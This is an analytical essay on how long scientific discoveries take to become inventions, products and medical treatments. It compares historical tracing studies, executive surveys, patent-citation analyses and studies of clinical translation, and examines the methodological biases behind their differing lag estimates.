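The researchers sorted events into three classes. Non-mission research was a search for knowledge without special regard to its use. Mission-oriented research was work to develop information for a specific application, before anyone had built a prototype. The third class was development and application. The researchers set no fixed limit on how far back an event could be, and the earliest dated from the 1850s. The history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, passes through work on ceramics, telecommunications and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

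About 70% of the events were non-mission research, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The study also shows how much of the research was complete at different times:

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events that had already happened | Mission-oriented events that had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

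Reading between the rows, the median non-mission event came roughly 25 years before the innovation and the median mission-oriented event roughly 15 years before.

These are the ages of the findings behind five successes, so they don't measure how long a typical discovery takes to be used. An old finding may also have been unusable until a newer one was made. Crystal chemistry from 1895 could not have led to computer memory by 1910, because there were no computers. The figures do show that discoveries can remain useful for decades, and that counting only the latest research would miss most of what these innovations needed.

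### Why the two studies disagree

The usual explanation is that TRACES covered a longer period before each innovation. A rough test using its own figures starts with 100 events, 70 of them non-mission. If events more than 20 years older than the innovation were excluded, 21 non-mission events would remain, along with 19 to 30 of the others, depending on how many belonged to late-stage development. Non-mission research would then make up 41% to 53% of the total. The shorter horizon therefore makes a large difference, but not nearly enough to account for Hindsight's one or two events in 710.

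The choice of cases probably explains much of the rest. Hindsight compared new weapons with old weapons of the same kind. Minuteman I and Minuteman II were both solid-fuel missiles with inertial guidance, so the comparison left out any science that made such missiles possible. TRACES chose things that had hardly existed before, and stopped counting when each one appeared. It left out the later improvements, which come mostly from engineering and were all that Hindsight studied.

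The two studies also labeled events differently. TRACES let each team classify events independently, under less detailed rules than Hindsight's. A TRACES team could count the first demonstration of a new concept as non-mission research if the researcher had no specific application in mind, whereas a Hindsight team might have called the same work technology. The sponsors' interests may have influenced these classifications, since the Defense Department wanted weapons from its research budget and the National Science Foundation needed a case for research without a stated purpose.

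Critics attacked Hindsight soon after its first results came out. Some wrote to the journal *Science* to complain about the study's short time horizon. Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who had worked at the National Science Foundation, objected among other things to the equal weight the study gave every event, which made the transistor count for no more than a better way to weld aluminium.

The project answered that a transistor would have been of little value in a missile's guidance computer if the other components had remained large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. It treated every part as equally valuable because the system needed them all. This argument is reasonable for one missile but works less well as a guide to research in general, because a better capacitor may improve a range of devices, while the transistor made whole industries possible. TRACES had a similar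 problem, since it too reported its results mainly as counts of events.

Hindsight's defenders have replied that its events became rare well before the 20-year limit, so a longer search might not have found many more. The uneven search weakens this argument. The teams stopped tracing many technologies at the date of the older weapon, and they relied partly on the memories of people still available to interview. Both practices would have made early events look scarce.

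The two results are compatible if they describe different stages of a technology's development. A new kind of technology may depend on decades of research that was not aimed at it, while its later versions may depend mostly on research that engineers ask for. The effect of faster discovery would then depend, as with CRISPR, on which kind of finding became more common.

### From conception to realisation

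In the early 1970s the National Science Foundation paid for a third study, by the Battelle research institute. Battelle's researchers kept three of the TRACES cases and added seven more. They tried to avoid giving every event equal weight by picking out a smaller set of "decisive" events from the significant ones. Non-mission research made up only a minority of the decisive events, so the results were closer to Hindsight's than TRACES's had been.

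They also measured a more definite interval, from when someone first conceived of the innovation in roughly its final form to when it first became a usable product or method.

| Innovation | First conception | First realisation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart pacemaker | 1928 | 1960 | 32 |
| Input-output analysis in economics | 1936 | 1964 | 28 |
| Hybrid corn | 1908 | 1933 | 25 |
| Electrophotography (photocopying) | 1937 | 1959 | 22 |
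| Magnetic ferrites | 1933 | 1955 | 22 |
| Hybrid small grains | 1937 | 1956 | 19 |
| Green Revolution wheat | 1950 | 1966 | 16 |
| Organophosphorus insecticides | 1934 | 1947 | 13 |
| Contraceptive pill | 1951 | 1960 | 9 |
| Videotape recorder | 1950 | 1956 | 6 |

The mean lag is 19.2 years and the median 20.5, but the range, from 6 to 32 years, is more informative than either. The starting point is much later than in TRACES. The videotape recorder took six years from conception, but the lag would be 58 years if counted from Valdemar Poulsen's demonstration of magnetic sound recording in 1898. Ferrites took 22 years by Battelle's dates and nearly 60 from the crystal chemistry of 1895.

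The end dates are also debatable. The pacemaker's 32-year lag ends with the implanted devices of 1960, but the Boston cardiologist Paul Zoll was already keeping patients alive with an external pacemaker in 1952. Using that date would shorten the lag to 24 years. Ten famous successes are also weak evidence about ordinary innovations.

### Mansfield's surveys

For a study published in 1991, Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, drew a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven industries: information processing, electrical equipment, chemicals, instruments, drugs, metals and oil. He asked their executives how many of the new products and processes the firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have been substantially delayed, or never developed, without recent academic research.

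The firms said that about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes depended on recent academic research, and that such research had given very substantial help with another 8% of products and 6% of processes. The share of products that depended on it varied widely by industry, at 27% in drugs and about 1% in oil.

For the innovations that depended on academic research, the mean lag between the end of that research and the first commercial introduction was about seven years. Mansfield's 1998 update covered innovations from 1986 to 1994. The share that depended on academic research had risen to about 15% of products and 11% of processes, and the mean lag had fallen to about six years.

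Mansfield improved on tracing by not picking innovations for their fame, so his sample included many ordinary products, most of which owed nothing essential to recent academic work. But he still asked only about products that had reached the market, which left out those that failed earlier. Edgar Pessemier, a marketing scholar, estimated in the 1960s that of every ten products to emerge from research and development, five failed in product and market tests and only two became commercial successes.

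The bigger problem is that Mansfield defined "recent" research as research from the 15 years before the innovation, so no lag in his survey could be longer than 15 years. If the relevant research had been spread evenly across those 15 years, the mean lag would have been seven and a half years. His mean of seven years is so close to this that the 15-year cutoff may account for much of it.

Battelle's list shows how strong the effect can be. Only three of its ten innovations took less than 15 years, and the mean for those three is 9.3 years, less than half the mean for all ten. Similarly, a firm that launched a compact disc player in 1982 could not have counted Schawlow and Townes's 1958 laser design, because it was 24 years old.

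Mansfield had a good reason for the limit, since executives can give sensible answers about research that their own staff remember using, but would struggle to say how their products depended on the physics of the 1920s. But the limit means that his survey understates both the share of products that depend on academic research of any age and the time that such research takes to become useful. The seven-year figure is best read as the lag for academic research that firms use fairly quickly.

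### Gellman's 7.2 years

In the mid-1970s, the consulting firm Gellman Research Associates studied nearly 500 major innovations for the American government. The innovations had reached the market between 1953 and 1973 in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan and France. The figure usually quoted from the study is similar, a mean of 7.2 years between invention and first introduction to the market.

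Gellman's and Mansfield's figures cover different periods, so they don't confirm each other, though people sometimes treat them as if they do. Mansfield measures from the end of the academic research, while Gellman measures from the invention and leaves out the time taken by any earlier research. The two means also can't be added to give a total, because they come from different innovations and the periods may overlap.

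In Gellman's data, the mean wait for American innovations fell from 8.4 years in 1953–62 to 6.4 in 1963–73. In Britain it rose from 5.1 to 7.5, and in France and West Germany it hardly changed. The foreign samples are small, so the British rise may mean little, but the American fall alone is not good evidence that the wait was getting shorter in general.

Gellman's mean is less than half of Battelle's, even though both studies measured the time from an idea to its first use. This is partly because Battelle started at conception, which can come well before a working invention. Battelle also chose ten landmarks, while Gellman's much larger list probably includes more innovations that needed only modest changes to existing products. Gellman's 7.2 years is probably the better guide for a firm with a working invention. It is almost no help to someone who has just published a discovery, because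 neither study measured how long discoveries wait for an inventor.

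## How long before patents cite a scientific paper

Researchers can use patents to measure the lag between a discovery and an invention that draws on it. A patent lists earlier work relevant to the invention, often including scientific papers, and both patents and papers are dated, so researchers can measure millions of lags without relying on executives' memories or choosing famous cases. But their averages range from under 4 years to more than 20, largely because they have measured different intervals.

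### What a patent's citation records

Scientists cite papers to give credit and show what they built on, but patent citations serve the legal purpose of identifying "prior art", the earlier work an examiner needs to decide whether an invention is new. American applicants must disclose any relevant prior art they know about, and the examiner then searches for more. Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González (2025) point out in *Linking Science and Industry* that applicants have a reason to keep the list short, because prior art limits what they can claim.

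The lag depends on who added the citation. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) traced US patent citations to 23,432 papers from four leading conferences on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Examiners added papers that were 6 years old on average, while applicants added papers that were 11.8 years old on average.

The measured lag also depends on which part of the patent researchers look at. The front page carries the official list of prior art, which lawyers usually handle. The technical description further in may also mention papers, and inventors often write much of it. Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat (2019) found in *In-Text Patent Citations* that only 24% of the academic articles cited on front pages also appear in the text, and only 31% of those cited in the text also appear on the front page. The text is probably the better guide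 to what inventors had read, but most estimates of the lag rely mainly on front pages.

Interviews with inventors suggest that patents' citations to papers are an informative but very noisy sign of the science behind an invention. In interviews cited by Cao and colleagues, 36 inventors rated 44% of their patents' scientific references as important or very important, and another 34% as background. Citations also miss some of the science that inventors used. Ke (2020), in *Technological impact of biomedical research*, cites a Belgian study in which 30% of the patents that had drawn inspiration from science cited no papers.

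### Matching the references and choosing a date

References in patents are free text and often contain mistakes. One Apple patent on touchscreen controls cites a 1985 conference paper on a multi-touch tablet but gives the year as 2000. A program that used the stated year would date the paper 15 years too late.

Researchers therefore match each reference to a database of papers and use the publication date listed there. In *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, Ke (2018) first pasted the whole reference into the search engine of PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. If that failed, Ke used software to split the reference into its parts, then searched for a paper with the same author, journal, year, volume and first page, or one that matched on any four of the five. In a check of 208 random references, the method found 117 of the 123 papers that a person could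 find, and made no false matches. Errors of this size are too small to explain why estimates of the lag differ by a decade.

The choice of patent date makes more difference. Apple applied for its touchscreen patent in January 2005, and the patent office granted it in August 2012. The lag from the 1985 paper is 20 years to the application and 27 to the grant. Apple's wait was unusually long, but two or three years is common, so a lag counted to the grant includes time the application spent waiting at the patent office.

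### Citation distance

Most papers never appear in any patent's list of references, but a patent may cite a later paper that built on them. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured these indirect links in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. They defined the citation distance, D, of each document as the smallest number of steps to the other side of the boundary between papers and patents:

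- For a paper, D = 1 if a patent cites it. Otherwise, D is one more than the smallest D among the papers that cite it.
- For a patent, D = 1 if it cites a paper. Otherwise, D is one more than the smallest D among the patents it cites.

To calculate the distances, a computer starts with every patent that cites a paper directly and gives both the patent and the paper a distance of 1. It then gives a 2 to any unlabelled paper that a distance-1 paper cites, and to any unlabelled patent that cites a distance-1 patent. It continues with 3, 4 and so on until it can't label any more documents. No chain of citations leads from a patent to the remaining papers, or from the remaining patents to a paper.

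Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem, an engineer uses it to filter noise, and a third researcher applies the filter to hearing aids. A company then patents a hearing aid, and another patents an improvement.

| Document | What it cites | Citation distance | Years before the 2007 patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem, 1985 | – | 3 | 22 |
| Noise filter paper, 1994 | Theorem | 2 | 13 |
| Hearing aid paper, 2001 | Noise filter paper | 1 | 6 |
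| Hearing aid patent, 2007 | Hearing aid paper | 1 | – |
| Improvement patent, 2014 | Hearing aid patent | 2 | – |

A new patent can shorten these distances. If a phone company applies in 2012 for a patent that cites the noise filter paper directly, the filter's distance falls to 1 and the theorem's to 2. But the theorem's new route takes 27 years, compared with 22 for the old one, so the route with the fewest steps isn't always the quickest.

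Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 80% of papers with at least one citation link forward to a patent through a chain of citations, and that 61% of patents link back to a paper. The linked documents are typically two to four citations from the nearest patent or paper. The mean delay was 6.66 years when a patent cited a paper directly and roughly 20 to 23 years when they were six citations apart, so each extra citation added about three years.

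In Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), Jones describes this as relatively quick, with discoveries paying off in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future". That fits the averages, but the data could not have shown a 100-year lag. The papers date from 1945 onward and the patents run to 2015, so no link could be longer than 70 years. The payoff here is a patent, which may come long before a product or never lead to one.

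The distance between papers and patents varied a good deal by field. Papers in nanotechnology and computer science were among the closest to patents. Mathematics papers were the least likely to be cited directly by a patent, although many were cited indirectly. Patents in nanotechnology, biomaterials and computing were the most likely to cite papers, and patents for locks and envelopes were the least likely.

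The 80% figure is not strong evidence that most science is useful, because citation networks are so dense that almost any paper will eventually connect to a patent. Ke notes that patents directly cite only 4.4% of the papers in Ahmadpoor and Jones's data. But a paper cited by ten others, each cited by ten more, has 110 later papers that could link it to a patent. If patents cited papers at random, and each of those 110 had a 4.4% chance of a direct citation, the original paper would have a better than 99% chance of being within three steps of a patent.

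The differences between fields show that patents don't cite papers at random. Papers cited directly by a patent are also four times as likely as others to be among the most cited in their field, according to Kellogg Insight. But a chain of several citations between a patent and a paper is weak evidence that the invention needed the paper.

### The wait for a first citation

Estimating when a new paper will first be useful to an inventor requires a different figure, the time from publication to the first patent that cites the paper. This figure is measured forward from publication, so it is subject to censoring, meaning that the wait is unknown for papers that no patent has cited by the time the data end.

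Including recent papers can make the average wait look much shorter. In human–computer interaction, Cao and colleagues found an average wait of 7.5 years among papers that a patent had cited by 2018. The average rose to 10.4 years when they kept only papers published before 2000, which had had at least 18 years to be cited.

The shortest estimate in circulation is probably low largely because of the same problem. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) describes a European Research Council study of 6,671 basic research projects that the council funded between 2007 and 2016. For papers cited in patent applications, the wait averaged 3.7 years, and for a few it was 10 or even 12. The projects could not have published much before 2008, so hardly any paper had been out long enough to show a wait of more than 14 years.

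By a rough calculation, such a window could cut the measured wait by about half. If the true waits were spread evenly between 0 and 19 years, averaging 9.5, and the council could follow its papers for anything from 4 to 14 years, the citations it saw would have an average wait of about 5 years. The rest of the gap may be real, or it may come from using patent applications rather than grants. The council also found that 40% of the projects had a patent citation, but a project can publish dozens of papers, so the share of papers with one was presumably much lower.

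Ke covered a longer period, using 3.7 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 1999 and patents granted up to 2012. Patents cited about 11% of the papers, and the first citation came an average of 9.55 years after publication, with a standard deviation of 5.5 years. Ke counted a paper once for each field it belonged to, which gives extra weight to papers that cross fields. In Ke's earlier study, which covered a wider range of years, only 30% of the papers that patents eventually cited had their first patent citation within five years. Patent citations peaked at a median of 8 years after publication, compared with 4 years for citations in other papers.

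But the average of 9.55 years also depends on when the papers came out. Ke reports that scientific references in US patents doubled every 2.9 years between 1976 and 1998. Even if inventors knew about a useful paper from 1980, it may have gone uncited until the 1990s partly because earlier patents cited so few papers.

Ke also tested whether basic research takes longer to reach patents, as the linear model would suggest, and found the opposite in biomedicine. Patents cited 13.8% of the most basic papers and 4.5% of the least basic, and among the cited papers, the basic ones had waited less time. The result makes sense because "basic" here means research on cells and animals rather than patients. A paper about a protein may lead to a patentable molecule after a few months' work, whereas a paper comparing two surgical operations may contain nothing to patent. Papers that combined topics in new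 ways also reached patents sooner.

### The age of the papers a patent cites

Most published estimates of the lag start from a patent and look back at the papers it cites. The patent's list of citations is complete on the day it comes out, so there is no need to wait for later ones. But this method measures the age of the papers a patent cites rather than how long a new paper takes to be cited. A patent that cites papers aged 2 and 4 years has an average lag of 3 years. If it also cites a 24-year-old classic, the average rises to 10 years, although the two recent findings reached the inventor just as quickly.

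Cao and colleagues measured this age for human–computer interaction and, in a similar way, for three other areas of computer science. They also counted how many of the papers were cited by at least one patent.

| Field | Share of papers with a patent citation | Average age of cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 25% | 10 years |
| Human–computer interaction | 20% | 10.5 years |
| Natural language processing | 11% | 13 years |
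| Artificial intelligence | 5% | 17 years |

Energy patents show a similar range. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) compared "clean" technologies with "dirty" ones such as fossil fuels. In the decade to 2015, the most recent in the data, the papers cited by clean-energy patents were about 8 years old on average, and those cited by dirty-energy patents were about 11. These figures count to the patent application and would be a few years higher if they counted to the grant.

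They suggest that the 8-year lag is a significant part of the total wait for clean energy, and that governments should therefore fund the underlying science soon. That may well be good advice, but the average age of references doesn't show how long patents would take to cite a new finding from that funding, for the same reason that the 24-year-old classic doesn't show that anyone was slow.

### How quickly companies pick up research

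According to Kellogg Insight, researchers at universities and non-profit institutions wrote nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly, while firms own most of the patents.

Patents seem to cite a finding sooner when their inventors learn of it early. In Cao and colleagues' data for 2018, the average lag was below 6.3 years when inventors cited their own papers and above 14.6 years when they cited other people's. Patents also cited a larger share of papers from company laboratories than from universities. In human–computer interaction, the share was 65% for Xerox, 36% for Microsoft, 27% for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 25% for Carnegie Mellon. The gap between companies and universities shrinks when self-citations are excluded.

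Better communication between universities and firms would not remove all of the eight-year gap. Inventors who cited their own research already knew it, yet the work they cited was often several years old. Self-citations also tend to be recent for reasons unrelated to communication. Inventors can't cite papers of their own from before their careers began, and people tend to patent the findings closest to a product.

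### Papers that slept

A few papers go almost unnoticed for years and then become popular. Researchers who study citations call them "Sleeping Beauties". In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, van Raan (2016) defined them as papers that averaged no more than one citation a year in their first ten years and at least five a year in the next ten. Among papers from 1980 to 1994, van Raan found 389 in physics, 265 in chemistry, and 367 in engineering and computer science.

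Patents cited 16% of the Sleeping Beauty papers in physics, 23% in chemistry and 29% in engineering and computer science, compared with about 4% of all papers. The comparison is a little unfair because a Sleeping Beauty must eventually collect at least 50 citations, which most papers never do, and other studies show that papers popular with scientists are more likely to appear in patents. The first patent citation came after an average of 13.7 years in physics, 12.4 in chemistry and 11.8 in engineering and computer science. The longest wait was 29 years, for a paper on the elastic properties of polymer composites.

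Inventors sometimes notice a paper before scientists do. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) examined Sleeping Beauties, papers that are rarely cited for years and then cited often. It found that patents cited a growing share of them while scientists still rarely did. Only about one in a thousand medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years became a Sleeping Beauty, so the waits of 12 to 14 years have a strong survivorship bias.

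Patents can also start citing an old paper in large numbers for reasons that have little to do with inventors discovering it. Ke lists the ten biomedical papers with the most delayed recognition in patents. Seven have between 294 and 325 patent citations each, although they cover subjects as different as cow retinas, ovarian tumours and the enzymes of a sea fish. The most likely explanation is that one large family of related patents cites all seven, perhaps because a lawyer copied the same list of references from one application to the next.

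### Whether the lag is changing

The papers that patents cite have been getting older. Perrons and colleagues found that their average age in clean energy has risen from about 5 years to about 8 since the 1980s. In human–computer interaction, it rose from around 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. For science as a whole, Cao and colleagues cite work by Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi that puts the average at about 8 years in the 1990s and about 15 in 2018.

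In human–computer interaction, at least part of the rise was inevitable as the field grew older. The data begin in 1980, so a patent from 1989 could not cite a paper more than nine years old. This may also explain why the lag was about three years shorter for UbiComp, the newest of the four conferences. Cao and colleagues suggest instead that UbiComp's lag was shorter because research on working systems spreads faster.

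A young field can't explain the rise across all of science. Growth in the literature can't explain it either, since it makes the average reference younger. Online databases have made old papers much easier to find, and longer reference lists may include more of them. Cao and colleagues also measured the age of the newest paper cited in each patent, which adding older references can't increase. It rose too, from less than 5 years to around 10 by 2011, before falling slightly. But they counted only papers from the four conferences, so the youth of the field also affects this result.

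For Sleeping Beauties, by contrast, the wait for a first patent citation seems to have shortened. In van Raan's data, it fell by about five years between papers from 1980–82 and papers from 1992–94. In chemistry, it went from 14.7 years to 10.1. Van Raan urges caution because the waits vary so much within each group and most groups contain fewer than 30 papers. The periods are also hard to compare because the patent data ended in about 2012, so a paper from 1980 had more than 30 years to receive a late first citation and a paper from 1994 had fewer than 20. Patents were also citing far more science by then, which gave every paper more chances of an early citation.

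These trends are compatible, because one concerns the age of everything that patents cite and the other concerns how soon patents first cite a few unusual papers. Both are also biased toward the direction they show. A fairer test would follow the papers from each year for the same length of time, say ten years, and compare the shares that patents had cited by then. Without that, the evidence for a general slowdown is suggestive at best, and there is hardly any for a general speed-up.

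A more recent study by Dorta-González and colleagues analysed 117,590 papers from 2014 to 2023. It left out papers that patents had not yet cited, so it can't show how long patents now take to cite a paper. Among the papers it included, those with free copies in online repositories tended to have more patent citations. Paywalls may therefore cause some of the lag, although researchers may also be more likely to post their best work.

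### AI papers and patents

The 17-year figure for AI is surprisingly long for a field with such close ties to industry, and it is a poor guide to how quickly companies take up AI research now. It covers papers from only two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and leaves out NeurIPS, where much of the research on modern neural networks appeared. IJCAI dates from 1969, so there are decades of older papers for patents to cite. The data also end in 2018, before most of the recent boom.

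Citations may be especially bad at recording the fastest transfers in AI, because the discoverer and the user often work for the same company. Google applied for its first patent on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in May 2017, about three weeks before its researchers released their paper. Similarly, Charpentier and Doudna's team applied for a CRISPR patent in 2012, a month before publishing. The lag from paper to patent application is slightly negative in both cases. Inventors often apply first because in many countries they can lose the right to a patent if they publish beforehand. Many AI companies also put new methods straight into their software without patenting them, so patent records miss those transfers entirely.

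### Between the patent and the product

A patent can come long before a product, or after it. Apple was selling the iPhone in 2007, five years before the patent office granted the touchscreen patent that cites the 1985 tablet paper. Perrons and colleagues note that the law requires an inventor to have reduced an invention to practice, but that patents vary greatly in whether a working device exists. Most patented inventions never reach the market, so a citation doesn't prove that anybody sold or used anything based on the paper.

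A citation also doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper. The biomedical paper with the most patent citations in Ke's data is a 1990 article in *Science* about which changes a protein can tolerate. It had 2,748 citations from patents and only 385 from other papers. Biotechnology patents often cite it in a standard passage that helps the owner claim slightly altered versions of a protein as well as the original. Most of those inventions would probably have existed without the article.

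Medical treatments take particularly long to reach patients after they are patented. A company usually patents a new drug before testing it in people, because the trials are too expensive to risk without protection from competitors. When a drug patent first cites a paper, most of the testing of whether the treatment is safe and effective is usually still to come.

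## From laboratory finding to medical practice

Medical researchers have measured lags more often than anyone else. They call the passage from laboratory finding to tested treatment to routine care "translation", and they most often quote 17 years as the time it takes.

### Where the 17 years came from

The usual source is a 2000 review, *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, in which Balas and Boren looked at nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and eye examinations for people with diabetes. For each one, they divided the share of patients getting it by the number of years since a landmark trial. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a procedure would take 15.6 years to go from no patients to half of them.

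They then split the 15.6 years into at least 6.3 years for evidence to get into reviews and textbooks, and the remaining 9.3 years for doctors to act on it. Adding about a year for submitting and publishing the original research brings the total to roughly 17 years.

The calculation is fragile. Only four of the nine procedures had reached half of patients, so for the other five the 50% mark was a projection. Balas and Boren also averaged the speeds at which use spread, which gives slow procedures less weight than averaging the times would. If each usage figure dates from the year of its cited source, cholesterol screening was on course to reach half of patients in about 8 years, and clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks in 45. The nine times then average about 20 years rather than 15.6.

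Morris and colleagues also found a weakness in the estimate for reviews and textbooks. It relied on a study that gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and Balas and Boren used the lower figure. Using the higher one would raise the total from 17 years to 23.

Two other studies also arrived at 17 years, but they measured different things. Jonathan Grant and colleagues took five advances in the care of newborn babies and followed citations back through four generations of papers. Artificial surfactant, which keeps premature babies' lungs open, took 13 years to pass through the four generations, feeding through a vein took 21, and the other three advances took 17. Katja Wratschko put the time from discovering a drug to selling it at 10 to 17 years, typically 12. The three results can't confirm one another, because 17 was a sum of separate averages for Balas and Boren, the median of five cases for Grant,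 and the upper end of a range for Wratschko.

The number spread anyway. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential report on American health care, cited Balas and Boren for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" between the discovery of better treatments and their use in routine care. According to a popular version, repeated in *Optimizing Cancer Care Delivery through Implementation Science*, it takes 17 years for 14% of original research to enter routine practice.

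By April 2025, other papers had cited Balas and Boren's review 2,237 times. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, checked 135 recent articles that cited it and found that 77 repeated the 17-year figure. They object that the evidence dates from before 2007 and that nobody has worked out how fast doctors should adopt new practices.

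Newer evidence gives a similar number for part of the path. In *Revisiting time to translation* (2021), Khan and colleagues measured how long five practices for preventing cancer or catching it early took to go from a landmark publication to use by half of the people eligible. The lags ranged from 13 to 21 years and averaged 15. But the team chose practices with readily available data on uptake, and all five had come into wide use. The lag also depends on which publication is counted as the start. Mammography was the slowest of the five, at 21 years, yet Balas and Boren's figures imply that it took less than 11. They counted from a 1982 paper that reported a screening trial's results after 10 to 14 years of follow-up, when mammography was no longer new.

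### What became of 101 promising findings

All of these studies began with practices that doctors had already accepted. Measuring how often laboratory findings become treatments requires starting with a group of findings and following them forward in time.

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues assembled one for *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). They searched six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 and picked out 101 papers that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, about 20 years later:

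- 27 of the 101 had led to at least one published randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment
- 19 had led to a trial with a favourable result
- 5 had led to a treatment that regulators had licensed
- 1 had led to a treatment that doctors used widely

Nearly three-quarters of the findings never reached a randomised trial. Only about a quarter of the findings that had a favourable trial led to a licensed treatment.

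Some of the findings may have led to treatments after 2002, when the follow-up ended, but probably not many did. A finding that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later, so by the mid-1990s most of the untested findings had little chance of becoming treatments.

The best predictor of testing in people was a company's involvement in the original paper. When at least one author worked in industry, testing came about eight times as fast, although with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 3 to 19. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, a later summary of the same cohort, puts it at ten times for industry authors and three times for industry funding. Companies may well speed up testing, since they have the money and staff to run trials. But they also choose what to work on, and presumably prefer findings that already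 look close to a product, so the eightfold difference can't all be credited to their efforts. The figure also measures only how soon testing began, not whether the treatment worked.

The 5% success rate may seem low for papers in leading journals because it is measured against the scientists' own promises, and scientists have reasons to sound hopeful. The cohort also leaves out discoveries whose use nobody foresaw. Ishino's 1987 paper on the DNA repeats now called CRISPR would not have qualified even if it had come out a few years earlier, because he and his colleagues did not know what the repeats were for.

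### Tracing famous treatments backward

In a later paper, published in *Science* in 2008, the same group (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues) worked backward from treatments reported to be effective between 1990 and 2004 in at least one study with more than 1,000 citations. They traced each treatment to the first publication or patent on how to prepare, isolate or synthesise it. The cancer surgeon David Gorski quotes the results at length on the blog Science-Based Medicine.

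The median lag was 24 years, with quartiles of 14 and 44, as Morris and colleagues list in their table. Counting from the first description of any drug of the same type raised the median to 27 years.

These medians combine treatments that held up with treatments that didn't. The median was about 17 years for treatments whose benefits were confirmed by later research or never challenged, and 44 years for those that later research wholly or partly contradicted. Vitamin E and oestrogen, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s reported that they had implausibly large effects on survival. Their lags are long because researchers made doubtful new claims about old substances, not because medicine was slow to use a good discovery. The 17-year median is therefore the better guide to how long a genuine advance takes. Its match with Balas and Boren's number is another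 coincidence.

The median lag for these sounder treatments was 17 years, but individual lags ranged from 4 to 50 years. In Gorski's own field, the surgeon Judah Folkman proposed in 1971 that cancer could be treated by stopping tumours from growing new blood vessels, and it took about 30 years to develop such a treatment for patients.

Combining the two studies gives a crude estimate. If half of all successful treatments take more than 24 years to be proven, the 101 papers, which have led to five licensed treatments so far, might eventually lead to about ten. Even then, about nine in ten of the promising findings would not have led to a licensed treatment.

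### Thirty-six years from a drug target to a drug

Both of the group's studies required someone to choose a paper as the starting point. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017) tried to avoid that choice in *Timelines of translational science* by using the whole scientific literature to set the starting date.

Most modern drugs act on a target, which is usually a particular protein in the body or in a germ. McNamee and colleagues counted the papers published on each target and fitted a curve to the running total. Publications on a new subject typically begin with a trickle, then multiply at a fast percentage rate for years, and finally grow more slowly. The equation for the curve is

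log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the number the literature will eventually approach, r sets how quickly the curve rises, and t₀ is its midpoint. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the curve is a symmetrical S. The "initiation" point is where it bends upward most sharply, and the "established" point is where it levels off most sharply. Both follow from the equation, at 1.317/r years before and after the midpoint.

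On this curve, a target that will eventually have 10,000 papers has about 7 at initiation, 100 at the midpoint and 1,430 when it becomes established. If going from initiation to establishment takes 25 years, the literature grows by an average of about 24% a year over that period. The name "established" is slightly misleading, because six-sevenths of the papers are still to come. But the period of fastest percentage growth has ended, and McNamee and colleagues think this may be when researchers have answered enough of the basic questions to design a drug sensibly.

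The team applied the model to the 138 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2010 to 2014. For 17 of them the target was uncertain, and for another 19 the curve didn't fit. Among the remaining 102, the median initiation date was 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to an established target, 28 years to the start of human trials and 36 years to approval. The trials and review together took a median of 8 years, so most of the wait came before anyone tested the drug in a person.

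No drug was approved before its target was established. Earlier work by the same group similarly found that attempts to develop gene therapies and antibody drugs early in the growth of those fields all failed. The approval pattern isn't proof, because all 102 drugs were successes, and McNamee and colleagues say they would need a set of failed drugs to test the idea properly.

They also found that drugs entering trials before the established point spent an average of 11.5 years in trials, compared with 8.5 for drugs that entered later, and they suggest that developers work more efficiently once they understand the target. Some of that difference is probably an artefact. Every approval came after the established point, so the early group consists of drugs whose trials were under way when that point was reached. A long trial period is more likely than a short one to include any given date, so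 the early group would contain more slow drugs even if understanding the target made no difference.

### Why other studies of drugs get shorter lags

The 36-year median is much longer than earlier estimates. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson studied 21 important drugs from 1965 to 1992 and found an average of 25 years from the "key enabling discovery" to the market. Morris and colleagues list a version of this work with an average of 28 years and a range from 11 to 67. Jörg Eder and colleagues studied first-of-their-kind drugs approved from 1999 to 2013 and found a median of 22 years from the paper that identified the target or a promising compound.

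Nearly all of the gap comes from the studies' different start dates. Forty of Eder's drugs are also in McNamee and colleagues' sample, and for these the initiation point came an average of 12 years before the paper Eder's team chose as the start. Adding those 12 years to Eder's 22 gives 34, close to McNamee's 36.

For the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor, the model's initiation date is 1976, when researchers were starting to track how the disease passes through families. They identified the faulty gene in 1989. The FDA approved the drug in 2012, 23 years after the gene was identified and 36 years after initiation.

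| Counted from | Typical lag to approval or sale |
|---|---|
| Start of rapid growth in papers on the target | 36 years |
| Key enabling discovery | 25 years |
| Paper identifying the target or a promising compound | 22 years |
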